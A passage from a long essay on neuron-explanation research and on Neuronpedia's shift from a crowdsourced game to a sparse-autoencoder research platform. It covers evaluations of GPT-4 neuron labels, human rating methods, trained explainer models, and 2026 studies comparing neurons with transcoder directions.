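Huang and colleagues measured how much this matters for real neurons. They randomly chose 300 of the GPT-2 XL explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences, and the team checked whether the neuron activated on them. The team also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron, and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the explanation.

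The neurons activated on 64 percent of the phrases that fit their explanations (the precision). The explanations covered only half of the passages that activated the neurons (the recall). One neuron that GPT-4 had labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

Huang and colleagues explain the gap with an example similar to Lin's cat. In it, a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test would reveal the mistake only if one of its five random excerpts contained "2001". If one excerpt in a thousand does, the chance is about 0.5 percent. The explanation would almost always get a perfect score, although it is wrong about one of the two years.

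Their test is stricter than OpenAI's because it counts any activation above zero, so a faint response to Philadelphia weighs as much as a strong response to Wednesday. This may exaggerate the problem. They also found almost no relation between the original scores and their own measure (a correlation of −0.1), but all 300 explanations came from the narrow range above 0.8, so the result doesn't show that a score of 0.8 is no better than one of 0.2. The explanations did carry information about their own neurons, since they predicted nothing when the team paired them with random ones.

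The second part of the study is more worrying for anyone who wants to use explanations to change a model. Suppose GPT-2 XL is given the prompt "The year after 2023 is", and a researcher swaps in a neuron's activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. Huang and colleagues ran such swaps on groups of neurons that GPT-4 had labeled with the same concept, such as verbs or locations. For most tasks, the swaps had about as much effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons, though numbers were an exception. Swapping neurons that the team picked by measuring their activations on the relevant words had far more effect, but the team found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

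On this evidence, GPT-4's labels would have been a poor guide for finding a neuron like Lin's hypothetical one for violent actions. Players' labels might have been better, but the game rewarded players for the same kind of score.

### People as judges

Dig Mode relied on the idea that people could judge explanations where the simulator failed. Lee and colleagues also used human judges, but chose five of their paper's authors because they thought the task required too much attention and expertise to crowdsource. The judges did not know which prompt had produced each explanation. The explanations GPT-4 wrote with OpenAI's original prompt received an average rating of about 4.4 out of 5, although the neurons came from a group whose explanation scores averaged only 0.23.

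Part of that gap may come from the simulator, since the team used a weaker one than OpenAI had. But the judges also saw displays of the neuron's activations, where a phrase looks convincing if it fits the texts with the strongest activations. Explaining those texts is much easier than predicting the neuron's activation on every token.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier human studies in general on the grounds that raters who see only the top-activating inputs can tell whether an explanation covers them, but not whether it also covers many inputs that don't activate the neuron. If diggers judged explanations by the same clues that players had used to write them, Dig Mode had this weakness too.

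Their own study concerned image models. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to say whether a given image contained the concept named in an explanation, rather than whether the explanation seemed good. They computed the correlation between these answers and the neuron's activations. On a test with clear concepts such as "lizard", the workers were wrong about 13 percent of the time.

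That is a serious problem for rare concepts. If 10 images out of 10,000 show a lizard, a worker with this error rate would correctly mark about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. Repeated ratings help, but slowly. If one image in a hundred shows a lizard and workers err independently, the chance that an image shows one is only 31 percent after two workers both say yes. A third yes raises it to 75 percent.

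Oikarinen and colleagues cut the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720 with two changes. They showed workers more of the images that were likely to affect the result, then corrected for the uneven sample. They also combined the ratings using the known error rate instead of taking a simple majority.

Neuronpedia's volunteers may have been more careful than paid workers, but judging a neuron's role in a text is probably harder than spotting a lizard. By early 2024 the game had about one dig for every two explanations, so most explanations could not have had two independent checks.

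## Early 2024: the end of the game and the turn to researchers

The game got its first directions in fall 2023 from Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and their colleague Aiden Ewart. Lin found them less polysemantic than neurons, but only about 3,000 ever activated, and about 800 of those did so weakly. Lin didn't have the GPUs to make more, and the researchers were too short of time to do it.

OpenAI then released a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 small, in December 2023 according to Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small*. It had about 325,000 active directions, nearly nine for every neuron in the model. Lin uploaded them and tried them out in a post on January 31, 2024. The post was mainly for researchers and barely mentioned the game.

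### Looking for red

In *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*, Lin (2024) first looked for a unit that represented the color red. The site's new search ran a text through GPT-2 small and listed the 25 units that activated most strongly. A search for the single word "red" found a direction that responded to the token "red" anywhere, even inside "Credentials". Only about 35 percent of its activations were about the color.

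The sentence "My favorite color is red" worked better, once Lin sorted the results by their activation on "red". The best direction was in layer 1, and its top-activating texts included "red fruit" and "red door". When Lin replaced "red" with "crimson" in one of its texts, the direction still activated, though much more weakly. This suggests it responds to the color and not just the word.

Lin found neurons that responded to colors in general but none for red. He had the opposite problem with directions, where he couldn't find one for color in general and the closest candidate didn't activate on red.

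The tests also showed how top-activating texts can mislead. All 20 of the texts stored for one direction peaked on "love", and GPT-4 had based its explanation on that word. When Lin changed "love" to "like", the direction stopped activating, but "hate" activated it. Lin guessed that it responded to intense feelings. He proposed grouping near-identical texts to make the stored examples more varied.

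### The Odyssey test

For the second test, Lin used a one-sentence summary of the *Odyssey*. He took the 25 units of each kind that activated most strongly on it, and counted a match if a unit's activation peaked on the same token, or a closely related one, in both the summary and the unit's top-activating texts. When he searched all layers together, all 25 directions matched, compared with 4 of the 25 neurons.

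That result probably exaggerates the difference. Directions tended to have their highest activations in the first layers, and 22 of the 25 came from layer 0. Neurons had theirs in layers 10 and 11, which turned out to be their worst layers for matches. So the search was mostly comparing early directions with late neurons. Lin also searched each layer separately, which is fairer:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
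|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons matching, of 25 | 17 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 | 14 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Directions matching, of 25 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 7 |

Across all layers, 204 of 300 directions matched, compared with 132 of 300 neurons. Lin wrote that directions did better in every layer, but by his own figures neurons had one more match in layer 8 and the same number in layer 9. He was surprised that directions got so much worse in later layers and asked readers who knew more about sparse autoencoders to explain why.

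The test itself may be part of the explanation. Lin's favorite direction, in layer 7, responded to story synopses. A direction like that can activate most strongly on almost any word of a synopsis, so it could fail a token-matching test and still be meaningful.

This was an informal test on one passage. Lin was the only judge, and he knew which units were neurons and which were directions. Each layer also had about 27,000 directions and only 3,072 neurons, so there was a better chance of finding a direction that fit each word. That helps someone looking for a concept, but it doesn't show that a typical direction is easier to explain than a typical neuron.

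### The pivot

In February 2024 Joseph Bloom released another set of directions, this time for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. Bloom, an independent researcher and former data scientist, was training under Neel Nanda in MATS, a mentoring program for AI safety research. Lin uploaded the first 3,000 or so directions from each layer, and later all 294,000. Nanda thanked Lin and said he expected this "to go much better than neuron interpretability".

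These directions had problems too. When Bloom replaced the activations at one layer with their reconstruction from the directions, GPT-2 small's prediction loss rose from about 3.3 to as much as 3.6. One commenter compared this increase with the gap between models with 2.8 billion and 410 million parameters. Riggs then found that the reconstructions got much worse on texts longer than 128 tokens, the length Bloom had used in training.

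By February 9 Lin had spent all his grants and was paying for the site himself. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the programming, design and support. In a new funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, he asked for $250,000 to keep the site going for a year. He had also applied to OpenAI and the Long-Term Future Fund a few days earlier. In an update on the same page, Lin confirmed that Neuronpedia was now a tool for interpretability researchers and was "sunsetting previous gamification goals".

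The Long-Term Future Fund provided a year of funding. In March 2024 Lin and Bloom presented the new site in *Announcing Neuronpedia*. The site already had pages for more than 600,000 directions. Lin worked on it full-time, and Bloom helped decide what to build. They compared it to the shared databases that biologists use for genes and proteins.

Lin had wanted the game to get the public interested in AI safety. In the new announcement, Lin and Bloom wrote that Neuronpedia was not an AI safety organization and that it was testing whether it could speed up valuable research. They also asked "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that the site should then help people find that out quickly. Lin later added a note to the original *Neuronpedia* post warning that most of it was outdated.

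In 2025, Lin wrote that the game was interesting but not the most impactful use of the platform, because it was "catering to one facet of a specific research question". He wanted to serve more researchers with a wider range of interests, and credited Bloom with the change of direction.

I think the numbers alone would have forced some change, even if money had not been short.

By early 2024 the site had collected about 20,000 explanations in roughly half a year. At that rate, writing one explanation for each of the 600,000 directions would have taken about 15 years.

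### What the site kept

The new site kept many of the game's underlying features. Every unit still had its own page with its top-activating texts, and visitors could still comment, search and test units on their own text. Text testing had been an advanced option for players, but *Announcing Neuronpedia* described it as crucial for checking whether a researcher had understood a direction, since top-activating texts can mislead. The site also kept automatic explanation and scoring. It dropped the characters, the shop, the leaderboard and the stream of puzzles that had given players a reason to write explanations.

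Language models took over writing most of the explanations. At the relaunch, GPT-3.5 Turbo explained Bloom's directions using OpenAI's 2023 method, and Lin and Bloom called the results "not currently amazing". According to Lin, the site had more than 50 million explanations by March 2025, of which the players' roughly 10,000 would be about one in 5,000.

In 2026 a typical Neuronpedia page shows a short explanation, the method and model that produced it, and a button for generating another. The method labeled *oai_token-act-pair* is OpenAI's from 2023, which Lin adapted for newer models. Neuronpedia's newer method, *np_acts-logits-general*, gives the model fewer instructions and examples and relies more on its intelligence. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite explained a direction in Gemma 3 27B as "the concept of drift".

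The game scored every explanation a player submitted, but many of the automatic ones have no score. One of these is for a layer 10 direction that had puzzled Lin in the *Odyssey* test because it had nothing to do with the text. Neuronpedia still lists GPT-4 Turbo's vague explanation of it, about "specifying details or making lists", with the label "No Scores".

Researchers who want a score can now choose Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, which avoids one of the game's weaknesses. The method highlights tokens in a text and prompts a language model to predict whether they should activate the unit, given the explanation. It draws the activating texts from the whole range of activations, including weak ones.

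### Training a model to explain neurons

Lin had hoped to use the players' explanations to train models that explain neurons well, and had started on a dedicated scoring model. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research lab Transluce built both kinds of model without players.

They had GPT-4o-mini write 50 explanations for each of 2,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A small simulator they had trained for this picked the best one for each neuron. They then trained GPT-4o-mini to write explanations like the selected ones. For the final database, the trained model wrote 25 explanations per neuron, and the simulator again picked the best. The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron, while Lin had paid $0.24 to score a single explanation.

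Their comparison with people was much fairer than the game's. Four experts tried the task, and the highest scorer, a member of the team, explained 100 random neurons without seeing the model's answers. Like Lin's players, the expert could check the score and try again, and made about three attempts per neuron. On new texts, the expert's best explanations scored 0.55 on average and the model's scored 0.61. The model scored higher on 75 of the 100 neurons.

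The model had 25 attempts while the expert had three, and the simulator had been trained on explanations similar to the model's. With an ordinary simulator the gap was smaller, 0.38 to 0.34. Choi and colleagues also warn that a trained simulator can pick up patterns that mean nothing to a person, and their test texts were still mostly top-activating ones. But the result weakens the case for paying or persuading people to write explanations by hand, at least if the aim is a high score.

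A newer approach skips the search for a pattern in example texts. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes a pair of models developed at Anthropic. One turns a model's activations into a passage of English, and the other is trained to reconstruct the original activations from that passage. The better the reconstruction, the more information the passage must contain, so training needs little human labeling.

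Lin and Chanin gave the first of these models directions from a sparse autoencoder, and it sometimes produced reasonable explanations. They called the experiment "super unscientific" and didn't know why it worked. The models can also confabulate, meaning they produce wrong explanations.

### Neurons against directions, two years on

Lin's second worry in 2023 was that neurons might be the wrong unit. Most of the field came to agree, and directions score as more interpretable than neurons on the usual automatic tests. Later researchers cite *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) for this result. But two studies from 2026 report more favorable results for neurons.

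Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for circuits, the small sets of units that produce a particular behavior. One task was to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The parents". To test a circuit, they fixed every unit outside it at its average activation and measured how strongly the model still preferred "are" to "is":

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

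Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, averaged over many sentences. $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with only the circuit working normally, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit fixed. A score of 1 means the circuit is enough to produce the behavior by itself.

In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score, making neuron circuits about as small and faithful as circuits of directions. Earlier studies had often used the MLP's output, where the layer has already mixed its neurons, and circuits built from those outputs needed about 100 times as many units. Arora and colleagues also used a better method for estimating how much each unit contributes to the answer.

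They then asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons that contributed substantially to the answer. Using Transluce's automatic descriptions, they picked out 23 with clear meanings and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

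Huang and colleagues had found that GPT-4's labels were a poor guide to which neurons to change. Arora and colleagues probably got a different result because they first measured which neurons affected the answer, and used the descriptions only to interpret them. Even so, 257 neurons for one simple question is a lot for a person to read, and Arora and colleagues say neuron descriptions need to improve.

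The other study, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), compared neurons with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate what an MLP does to its input. It found that many transcoder directions are close copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies account for 58 to 83 percent of all activations. Lin had found similar "twins" in January 2024, such as a neuron and a direction in layer 5 that both responded to trains and shipping. He guessed that the direction gave most of its weight to that neuron.

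Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Most directions that appeared in both transcoders were copies of neurons. Even with a million directions, only about 22,000 appeared in both, close to the 20,480 units they got by counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Many other directions may therefore reflect the starting values more than anything in the model.

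Neurons were about as interpretable as transcoder directions when judged on their strongest activations, but less interpretable across the full range. This may be why some of Lin's players, who saw only top-activating texts, found neurons fairly easy to understand. However, GPT-2 small has an older MLP design than the models in either study, so the results may not apply to it.

Directions were also clearly better at picking out specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that responded to particular two-word phrases. The best direction activated most strongly on the right phrase about 76 percent of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. They also found that when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 responded, but none responded specifically to red. The transcoder had directions for red, each combining two to four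 neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski are not sure how far the model itself represents red in this way.
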